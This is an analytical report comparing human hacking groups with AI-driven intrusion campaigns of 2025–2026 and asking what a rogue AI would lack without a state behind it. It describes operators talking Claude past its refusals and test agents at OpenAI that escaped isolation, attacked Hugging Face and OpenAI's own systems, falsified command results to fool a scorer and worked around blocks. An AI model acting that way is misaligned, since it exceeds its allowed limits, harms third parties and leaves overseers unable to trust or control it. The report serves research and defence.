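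Leaks have exposed criminal gangs too. In February 2025 somebody calling themselves ExploitWhispers, who objected to Black Basta's attacks on Russian banks, published about 200,000 of the gang's internal messages. Black Basta was one of Conti's successors. Researchers used the messages to help identify the gang's leader, and some members seem to have moved to other gangs. But Black Basta had been largely inactive for weeks before the leak, which was probably not the only cause of its collapse.

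That autumn an anonymous account named KittenBusters began posting internal files from Charming Kitten, a group that researchers link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The files identified members and included their work reports. It is unclear whether an employee or a rival service was behind the account. Such uncertainty leaves a group's managers unsure whether to look for a disloyal colleague or a breach in their network.

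### The traces that AI agents leave

Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, report for Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, that AI agents left distinct traces in intrusions where they did much of the work. Faisal (2026) summarises their findings in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*. In all of the more than ten campaigns, the agents put headings in their commands and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half, defenders could also read notes in which the agent explained its reasoning, whereas human intruders rarely leave an explanation of each step on the victim's machine.

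The median gap between commands also fell, from 23.9 seconds while a person was typing to 1.4 seconds after an agent took over. Such speed helps an attacker finish before anyone reacts, but it is also conspicuous to defenders who look for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) likewise describes "machine-speed intrusions", and John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told SiliconANGLE that speed worries him most, citing criminals who ran a mass exploitation campaign in six hours. A rogue agent that needed to stay on a machine for months would have more reason to avoid notice than attackers like these, who may not care whether somebody notices them the next day.

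These traces help defenders recognise that an AI is at work, but not whose it is. Agents write new code for each target, so investigators find fewer reused tools that could link one attack to another. The headings appeared in every campaign, which suggests that they come from the models rather than from any particular attacker. Developers could remove such patterns in the next model, even by accident.

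An AI agent can also expose the person using it. In a separate case from 2026, Unit 42 studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who sent instructions to an agent through a messaging app. Following one of them, the agent opened a file server that made his entire workspace public, including access keys, target lists and logs of the agent's sessions. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said his team could read the instructions the attacker had given his AI models. The attacker had been careful elsewhere, emptying some folders after using them. Unit 42 placed him in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, partly through his public activity on GitHub.

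Unit 42 argues that autonomous agents create new security risks for attackers. The session logs support this, since a person working by hand would not have produced them. The open server is weaker evidence, because people have left servers open by mistake for years. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147* describes another group that used AI agents and left a server's files open to view, but either a person or an agent could have made that mistake.

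### Which failures would a rogue agent share?

A rogue agent would have no car registration, university history or food orders to expose it, and no unpaid staff to betray it. Investigators could still identify the model, perhaps from its behavior, but that would lead them to the model's developer, not necessarily to the machines running the agent.

Any people who worked for the agent would bring these weaknesses back. Someone who opened a bank account or kept a laptop running for it would have a phone and an address, and might hold a grudge. The agent might limit what each helper knew, as Conti did with its programmers, but a helper's payment records could still lead investigators to the agent's money.

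An agent could avoid reusing tools more easily than a human group could, because it could write new ones with little effort, but its copies would probably still repeat one another's mistakes. Every copy of Kim's tool had the same weakness, and every copy of an agent could share a flaw in judgement. If one copy mistakenly made its files public in response to a certain kind of request, the others might do the same.

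Penetration by a rival would probably hurt an agent most. Defenders who could secretly read the records its copies share would, like the Dutch in Moscow, see each replacement before it was useful. They might also learn why the agent made its choices, which the Dutch could only infer from the group's behaviour. But they would have to find the records first. SiliconANGLE reports that a group allegedly linked to China is suspected of running open-weight models inside its victims' cloud accounts. In such a case, the evidence may be on the victim's own systems, and no AI developer would have a log of it.

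### Would copies betray one another?

People have leaked hacking groups' secrets out of anger, for political reasons or for money. Peter Williams, for example, sold his employer's tools. Researchers disagree about whether copies of one AI model would do anything similar.

AI copies might stay loyal to each other because they start with the same weights and so probably want much the same things. If their shared goal is to bring about some result in the world, it makes no difference which copy survives to achieve it, so a copy would have little reason to betray the others in exchange for being spared.

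That argument fails if each copy cares about its own survival, because the copies would then have the same kind of goal but conflicting interests. A copy might also inform on the others without wanting anything in return. Developers train models to answer questions honestly and refuse to help with crimes, and some of this training could survive in an agent that has gone rogue.

There is very little direct evidence for either view. OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face intrusion, but agents that cooperate on a task may still inform on one another when they have something to gain. In the Zhuhai case, OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some requests and that its safety systems had flagged and disabled an account it believes the attacker used. This happened before Unit 42 shared its findings. The case is evidence that a developer can make its service unreliable for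 an attacker, but not that one copy of a model would inform on another.

If defenders captured one copy of a rogue AI agent and it refused to inform on the others, they would have little reason to expect the next copy to agree. Police who fail to persuade one member of a gang can still hope to persuade another.

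## How much of an intrusion campaign do AI agents now run?

In the most automated campaigns of 2025 and 2026, AI agents did nearly all the hands-on work, from finding a way in to sorting the stolen data. One system went from a newly published patch to a break-in without human involvement. People still chose whom to attack and what to do with the results, and they usually supplied the accounts and servers.

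In mid-2025 AI was still mostly an assistant. In the extortion case Anthropic disclosed that August, for example, a person directed Claude throughout. The change since then is hard to measure with a single number, because an agent can do most of the work while a person makes all the important decisions. Most figures also come from companies that saw only part of a campaign.

### The spying campaign of 2025

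Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 and confirms that the group got into "a handful" of its targets.

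The operators built a framework that divided each attack into tasks for several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to be security staff testing a client's defences. A person entered each target, and Claude then studied the target's systems without further guidance. Claude needed human approval to break into a network, to use stolen passwords to move further into it, and to finalise which data to take.

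Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it. People therefore accounted for about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples. Anthropic's figure for the whole campaign is higher, at 10 to 20%, perhaps because people also had to start each attack and check the results. Neither figure seems to include building the framework.

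Claude reported passwords that did not work, presented public information as an important discovery, and sometimes invented data. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. But the group had apparently already passed its access to some networks to other teams, and banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from those networks.

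Critics complained that Anthropic had published little technical evidence. Its report lists no indicators of compromise, so other security firms could not search their customers' networks for the same intruders. The group relied mainly on public tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware, but Anthropic could still have listed the addresses of the group's servers. The report also doesn't explain why Anthropic blames the Chinese state. The best evidence for the 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own record of what the operators asked Claude to do, which outsiders cannot check.

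### Attacks on governments in Mexico and Asia

Between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, a group that Trend Micro calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 broke into six Mexican government bodies with an AI agent's help. Trend Micro learned this from leaked conversations. The agent helped from the first break-in through movement between machines, and in some cases the group stole the data it wanted. Trend Micro matched the group to two other published accounts, one of which included indicators of compromise. This gives the case support that Anthropic's lacked.

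The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 was more automated. Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, describes eight AI agents that changed tactics whenever they got stuck. Liu, in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records in four days.

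The Israeli security firm Dream found the operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the attackers used open-source models and two popular agent frameworks. In sessions called "Learning Cycles", the system searched for published techniques suited to the government's equipment. It also expanded the operation to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, though Dream describes only scans of these.

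Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave a more modest account, saying the attackers had combined manual work with help from AI agents (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Cris Thomas, a security researcher, told Blanchard and Satter that a person had still chosen the target and set the objective. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reported that many security professionals also stopped short of calling the attack fully autonomous.

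These accounts may not differ much. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and wrote that people must carefully adjust a system this capable. Those people could have made the adjustments beforehand and then left the agents alone for four days, or stepped in repeatedly. The attackers' files might show which happened, but Dream declined to share them with Reuters. The ministry's statement is good evidence that an attack took place, but not that the agents ran it alone. Neither Dream nor the ministry confirmed who was responsible.

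A second campaign in Asia was discovered when its operator's server was left open to the internet. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes one operator with links to China who ran 66 AI-driven operations against governments and industry in 16 days and reached 48 systems. That is about four operations a day, which would be a lot for one person working by hand.

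Agents sometimes chose their own targets too. In the case Unit 42 traced to the Chinese city of Zhuhai, the agent decided the first product it was attacking offered too few vulnerable machines. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, it then compared ten product families and picked another. Scripted malware could not have made that choice, and the operator, who had sent the agent one instruction, did not tell it to switch.

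### Small teams and lone operators

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several campaigns the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These campaigns suggest that one person or a small team can now do work that used to need many skilled hackers.

One was a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. In spring 2026 this person attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist broke into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also built a search engine for people linked to the targeted movement and published it on the dark web. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access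 to a paid AI service, so other customers paid for the AI.

ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. After breaking into one software supplier, its affiliates collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In another attack, the affiliates went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. People decided how to make money from the results.

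A third group, in the Chinese city of Changsha, included two undergraduates and targeted about 50 organisations. Its agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of the group's agents kept working while their owners were away. Thirteen others collected public material, including American military documents, on a schedule. The group's interests matched those of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic does not say the group worked for the state. One of the students was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, so this may have been private work by people who hoped to enter the same market as i-Soon.

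CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes these cases as ending the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. But "state-level" is too strong if it means everything a state can do, because the hacktivist had AI in place of a large staff but lacked the legal protection that a state gives its hackers.

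More automation did not always mean more damage. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Its sample is also unusual, because the company selected its most notable cases and could see only what people did with Claude. Almost all of the cases involved its ordinary models, and none of the cyberattacks it found used Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, its most capable models. These campaigns therefore probably understate what an attacker with the best available AI could do.

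### Automatic retooling by a Russian group

A Russian spying campaign is the September case most relevant to the comparison with state-backed groups. Anthropic's attribution matches public reports that link the operators to Midnight Blizzard, also known as the Dukes. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. They also stole the software behind a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

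AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. If a product detected it, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer did. Other automated workflows researched and registered domains, set up servers and sent deceptive emails. According to Anthropic, people mainly stepped in to improve the workflows, though they also chose each target.

In 2014 the Dukes took about three weeks to alter two families of exposed malware. An agent could presumably do this much faster, but Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took. It says attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". The agents also changed only files and other traces, which are the easiest things to change on Bianco's pyramid. The group's ways of tricking people into giving up their accounts apparently stayed the same.

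This is still better evidence of adaptation than any botnet has provided. Nobody had written the replacement malware in advance or had to notice that the old version had stopped working. However, people had designed the replacement process, and the agents could test each version against a security product, which showed exactly when one had failed.

Anthropic's account also has some outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers had used hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malware, and Anthropic identifies this as one of the Russian group's methods.

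### Google's exploit_agent case

In September 2026 Google described attackers who used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours (ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). At the time, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Two months later it reported such a case in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026).

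*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. It combined several AI models and watched for patches to popular web software. When a patch appeared, the system worked out what flaw it fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it, with no person approving any of these steps. Google found the system and victims' data on a server that the attackers had left exposed. Most of the victims seem to have been French websites in media, entertainment and education.

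*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google did not name a group or a state. The main clue to who was responsible is the Russian-language comments in the code, but a Russian speaker may not work for Russia, and comments are easy to fake. The server also held scripts that removed rival attackers' backdoors. This would suit criminals competing for the same websites, but it does not rule out a state.

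Press accounts may overstate AI's role in the attack. Otto writes that AI ran it from end to end, but his quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting flaws. The server held separate scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, and it is unclear whether an agent or a person decided when to use them. The attack also depended on unpatched websites. Breaking into a particular well-defended ministry would be harder, because the system could not move on to the next website.

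Like other AI agents, exploit_agent left obvious traces. Google expects other attackers to copy the approach because such systems are cheap to set up. It has already seen intruders use public agent frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and targets in Asia, but the frameworks automated only some of the steps.

### Who ran the campaigns?

Only two of these campaigns have been publicly attributed to a state-backed group, and both attributions come largely from Anthropic. The table lists the main cases by how firmly each has been linked to a government.

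| Campaign | Who ran it | Link to a state | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 targets, 2025 | GTG-1002 | Chinese, according to Anthropic | Activity on Claude |
| Ukraine and Europe, 2026 | Operators linked to Midnight Blizzard | Russian, according to Anthropic and earlier reports | Activity on Claude |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | Suspected Chinese | Attackers' files online; Taiwan's own monitoring |
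| 66 operations in Asia | One operator | China-linked, according to VULONE | Exposed server |
| About 50 organisations | Group in Changsha | Possible, but not established | Activity on Claude |
| French websites | Russian speakers | None named | Exposed server |
| Mexican government bodies | SHADOW-AETHER-040 | None named | Leaked conversations |
| Software suppliers and their customers | ShinyHunters affiliates | None; criminals | Activity on Claude |
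| European political parties | One hacktivist | None | Activity on Claude |

Every case in the table became public because an AI company could see the attackers' requests or because the attackers' own records leaked. Attackers who run an open-weight model on a properly secured server would avoid both, so the public record probably leaves out the most careful ones, as it does with hacking groups.

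### Which attack was first?

Three of these campaigns have been called the first of their kind, each with a different qualification. Anthropic described its 2025 case as the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI "largely" carried out without human intervention. That claim is compatible with people approving the main steps. Some researchers still objected to the word "autonomous" because the campaign had needed significant human work.

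CNN reported that experts believed the Taiwan attack was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. AI agents had already broken into government systems before then. Anthropic reported successful intrusions at government agencies in 2025, and the Mexican attacks followed that winter. The Taiwan attack was therefore a first only if the agents worked alone, which Taiwan's own ministry disputes.

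Google makes a narrower claim than Anthropic, with better evidence that the AI acted without human approval. In Google's case, exploit_agent found and exploited flaws without human involvement in either step, whereas in Anthropic's case a person had to approve each exploitation. The title of Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) is broader than this evidence supports.

Counts of autonomous attacks also need careful reading. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but the list covers both AI systems that escaped containment and systems that attackers used on purpose.

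### Has the threshold for 2028 to 2030 already been met?

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guessed that fully autonomous campaigns at the level of a skilled criminal group would arrive between 2028 and 2030. To meet its threshold, an agent would have to match a ten-person team, which is RAND's OC3 level, and keep itself running. The table compares the parts of this threshold with the public cases.

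| Ability | Closest example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Break in without human direction | exploit_agent | Yes, against unpatched web software |
| Run a campaign through all its stages | Taiwan | Nearly, though people set it up and may have stepped in |
| Stay in well-defended networks for weeks or months | The 2025 spying campaign | Not shown, since people approved key steps and other teams apparently took over |
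| Coordinate many copies | Taiwan and the Changsha group | Yes |
| Set up infrastructure | The Russian group's domains and servers | Partly, through workflows that people designed |
| Obtain computing power | Criminals' automatic use of stolen API keys | Partly |
| Obtain money | None | No |
| Avoid shutdown | None | No |

The offensive abilities have arrived sooner than one might expect from this forecast. Eight months after it was made, attackers were already using a system that could break into websites unattended. The volume of work in some of the September cases may also be close to what a team of ten could do, though Anthropic does not measure them that way.

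The forecast may still be right, because the threshold requires one agent to have all of these abilities at once. The table's best results come from different systems with different operators. exploit_agent worked without supervision but attacked easy targets, while the agents that reached large technology companies in 2025 waited for approval. Someone could combine these strengths in one system before 2028, particularly since most of the cases didn't involve the best models available. The last two abilities may take longer to appear, or the agents may have had no reason to show them, since every agent in the table had an operator who wanted it to keep working.

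### What people still supplied

None of these agents chose its own purpose. The Zhuhai agent picked a new product to attack, but it was following its operator's instruction. The agents in Taiwan widened their search to energy companies after somebody sent them to attack the government. In the cases that Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the sale or use of what they stole.

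People also had to provide the computing power, although some had begun to automate this. One Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI company's testing system and took its API keys. His agents then switched automatically from his own keys to the stolen ones, and the operation attacked about 30 more AI companies in four days. He wanted access to an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt failed. An agent that did this for itself would need no account or money of its own as long as it kept finding keys. In this case, though, a person had built the system and chosen the AI industry as its target.

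No public account of these campaigns describes agents restoring the operation by themselves after losing both their servers and their access to a model. The Russian group's agents could rebuild malware that a security product had detected, but they needed Claude to do it. After Anthropic cut off the group's access, a person had to connect another model unless one was already in place.

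## Have AI agents attacked anyone without a human attacker behind them?

Yes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and into OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI had told the agents to attack practice programs, but nobody had told them to attack either company. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

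The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could redact non-public information.

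The team could not read so much material, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the team. Commenters on a LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to this reliance on the model, and some argued that OpenAI had too much control for the investigation to count as independent. The investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, so their account of who did what is more reliable than their findings about motives.

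### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some of those 198 may be impossible. The 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

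OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but both kinds of isolation failed.

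Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents took less than four hours to learn how to work out the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

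### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task asked for help in a place where other agents could see the message. That place became the main message board, and more than 50 agents were using it within hours.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next morning the same agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another agent was running commands on it. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines.

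Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of them were on 11 July. In a summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face says the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests.

Hugging Face inferred from these actions that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Under both explanations, the agents wanted a good score. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI model sorted these motives and METR did not check its work closely, so the exact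 numbers may be wrong.

### How the agents compared with a hacking group

| | State-backed groups | OpenAI's agents | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Return to the same targets for years | Worked for days and rarely gave up | Whether they would have continued after the tests |
| Shared knowledge | Colleagues share tools and access | Posted logins, exploits and notes for one another | What they shared outside the main board |
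| Division of labour | Managers assign work to specialists | Some agents coordinated and others took on separate jobs | How much the coordination helped |
| Changes after disruption | Replace tools and servers, often within weeks | Found ways around blocks within hours or days | What they would have done after losing their own computers |
| Concealment | Hide from defenders and investigators | Mostly tried to deceive automated systems | Whether investigators missed better-hidden tampering |

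The agents organised themselves quickly. The one that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so OpenAI would let it run for longer. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. It also appointed recruiters to find agents for risky experiments. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators assigned agents to different "lanes", and agents could veto a plan or ask one another to hold off.

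These rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead. Another complained that the others had ignored its requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. At least one still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Conti also had managers and specialists, but it had to pay them and keep replacing those who left. OpenAI's agents worked for one another without pay, and some accepted experiments that were likely to end their own runs. Many of these volunteers had little budget left or believed they had already ruined their chance of a good score. Recruiters pressured agents who were more reluctant.

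The agents also provide some evidence on whether copies of a model would betray one another. METR searched the transcripts for agents that thought of reporting the hacking to a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. A few agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But an agent that defenders captured and questioned might behave differently, because nobody had offered these agents anything for informing, and some thought they had no way to reach a person.

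### How the agents reacted to setbacks

OpenAI had disrupted the agents once, before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. In early July their activity crashed a service they all used. OpenAI revoked their credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had regained internet access and set up new message boards by a different method.

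This looks like a hacking group recovering from a takedown, and the recovery was faster than most. However, OpenAI's staff had started the tests again, so the agents did not have to find new computers or restart themselves. OpenAI also believes that training had taught the research model to use improvised message boards. If so, the model kept the habit after the messages were erased, much as a hacking group's members keep their experience after losing their servers.

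The agents dealt with many smaller obstacles themselves. For example, when Hugging Face rejected some of their connections as coming from bots, they looked for other ways to connect.

The agents coped less well with the disruptions that ended the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks something outside the agents shut them down. Activity fell sharply, although another agent was coordinating some of the remaining work by 13 July.

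Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents that day. One agent told the others that a stolen login no longer worked, and another assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An experienced hacking group would probably have suspected defenders had found it. METR's evidence ends on the same day, so it does not show whether the agents would eventually have tried another way in.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents had attacked it, and the disclosure says the company could not tell which model had driven the attack. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of AI, but commercial models then refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so it used an open-weight model.

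### What the agents tried to hide

The agents aimed most of their deception at the scorer they imagined. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the result of a command. All the cases it noticed were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scoring and monitoring systems use. But METR found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, so OpenAI's statement can be right only if those systems use a different record.

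The agents also tried to avoid automated security checks, but they rarely seemed to think about deceiving people. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face. For instance, one agent described a malicious change to the company's code as temporary diagnostics.

The agents did little to hide their plans from anyone who found the message board. METR used it to reconstruct who gave orders and what went wrong, much as researchers had used Conti's leaked chats. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs and deciphered most of the commands they had encrypted.

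### The intrusion into OpenAI's research computers

The agents had also been attacking OpenAI's systems. They concentrated on these again from 13 July, and gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers on 19 July. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face or affect customer data.

In a separate test on 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the service OpenAI had rebuilt. As far as OpenAI reports, this model had no part in the original break-in. For defenders, the effect is like a hacking group handing its access to another team, though the earlier agents may not have intended it.

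A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and stopped the tests. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still running.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. A team noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, and in June the staff handling another alert decided not to stop the test. OpenAI also says its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but that the system was not running on these tests.

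METR did not investigate the events after 13 July, so the account of this intrusion comes from OpenAI alone.

### Do the July events change METR's earlier finding?

METR had assessed a similar danger in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents operate without the company's permission. But it thought the agents could not make these deployments robust against a company actively trying to shut them down.

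The July events strengthen the first part of this finding, because agents organised a large unauthorised operation that lasted for days. But they did so inside tests that OpenAI had started, so they did not have to launch copies of themselves in secret.

The second part still holds, since OpenAI regained control after it recognised the problem and began stopping the models. The attempt in early July failed because OpenAI repaired the service but then let the same kind of agent use it again. The version staff found on 29 July suggests that even a determined shutdown can miss something, though OpenAI does not say this version was hiding or resisting. METR's finding also describes the models of early 2026, and newer ones may be harder to stop.

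### Does this happen outside hacking tests?

Agents doing ordinary work might behave better, because the agents in ExploitGym were told to hack, many were given impossible tasks, and they ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks other systems during ExploitGym. It found that the model's tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the company's public products.

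In experiments by Irregular, an AI security company, some agents given routine tasks took offensive actions to complete them, although nobody had asked them to break into anything. The experiments show that agents can behave this way under conditions a tester has chosen, but not how often it happens in real workplaces or whether such an agent could keep going after somebody tried to stop it.

Other AI companies have had similar incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

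### Were these agents a precedent for a rogue AI?

Schneier, a security expert, asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. The two may be similar legally, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit and official inquiries. But OpenAI's agents behaved much more like a hacking group than the worm did, because they kept finding methods that nobody had given them. The worm could not correct its author's mistake about how often it should copy itself.

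The main objection to calling the agents rogue is that they never had to keep running without OpenAI. They used outside resources, including a computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, but their models always ran on OpenAI's machines and at its expense. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". Nobody directed the attack, but OpenAI could stop the agents once it tried, so they were not fully rogue.

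For Hugging Face, the agents were much like a state-backed group. The company could remove them from its servers but could not reach the computers they were working from. OpenAI was unknowingly giving them the protection and resources that a government gives its hackers. When OpenAI withdrew that support, the agents had no other computers to run on.

OpenAI's agents are also an uncertain guide to how an agent that wants to survive would behave, because they had a different goal. They were trying to pass a test that would end their runs whether or not they passed, and some gave up their remaining time to help the others. An agent with a longer-term goal would have more reason to prepare for losing its computers, for example by finding money and somewhere else to run. OpenAI's agents had little reason to prepare, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence about whether they could have.

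## What would an AI adversary lack without a state behind it?

Without a state, a rogue AI agent would have nobody to protect the machines it runs on or to pay for new ones when it loses them. OpenAI provided both for its agents until it stopped its tests. A rogue agent might pay for new machines with stolen money, since North Korea's hackers have stolen billions of dollars, but protection would be harder to find.

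### What a state gives its hackers

A government can help its hackers in at least six ways. The table gives evidence for the value of each, mostly from groups described in earlier sections.

| Help from a state | Evidence that it matters | What a rogue agent would have |
|---|---|---|
| Safe haven | By 2019 police had arrested only 6% of the people named in American cases against state-linked hackers | No protection for its machines, except where local police don't cooperate |
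| Steady pay | APT1 recovered after five months of reduced activity, while Conti told its staff to take months off once their pay became unreliable | Whatever it earns or steals |
| Intelligence | Companies in China must report new software flaws to the government within 48 hours | Whatever it can discover or steal |
| New tools | Separate Chinese groups start exploiting the same zero-days at about the same time | Tools it writes itself |
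| Patience with failure | APT28 kept going through more than 20 public reports in a year, while the criminal group FIN4 apparently quit after one | No manager to give up on it, but it has to cover its own losses |
| Threat of retaliation | The US Treasury Secretary blocked sanctions over APT10 to protect trade talks with China | Only the damage it could threaten itself |

Of everything a state provides its hackers, an AI agent would probably need the tools least. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that a model anyone can download successfully attacked Firefox using about $1,000 of computing power.

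Most state-backed groups receive several kinds of help at once, so it is hard to tell from them how much each kind matters. Groups with only some of this help are more informative.

### Hackers arrested where they lived

Members of Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider had no safe haven. Both were loose groups of mostly teenagers and young adults, many of them British or American, who often got into large companies' systems by deceiving staff. Lapsus$ stole data from Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia in early 2022. That March, City of London Police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21. Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxford, hacked the games company Rockstar later that year while on bail for earlier attacks. In December 2023 a judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely.

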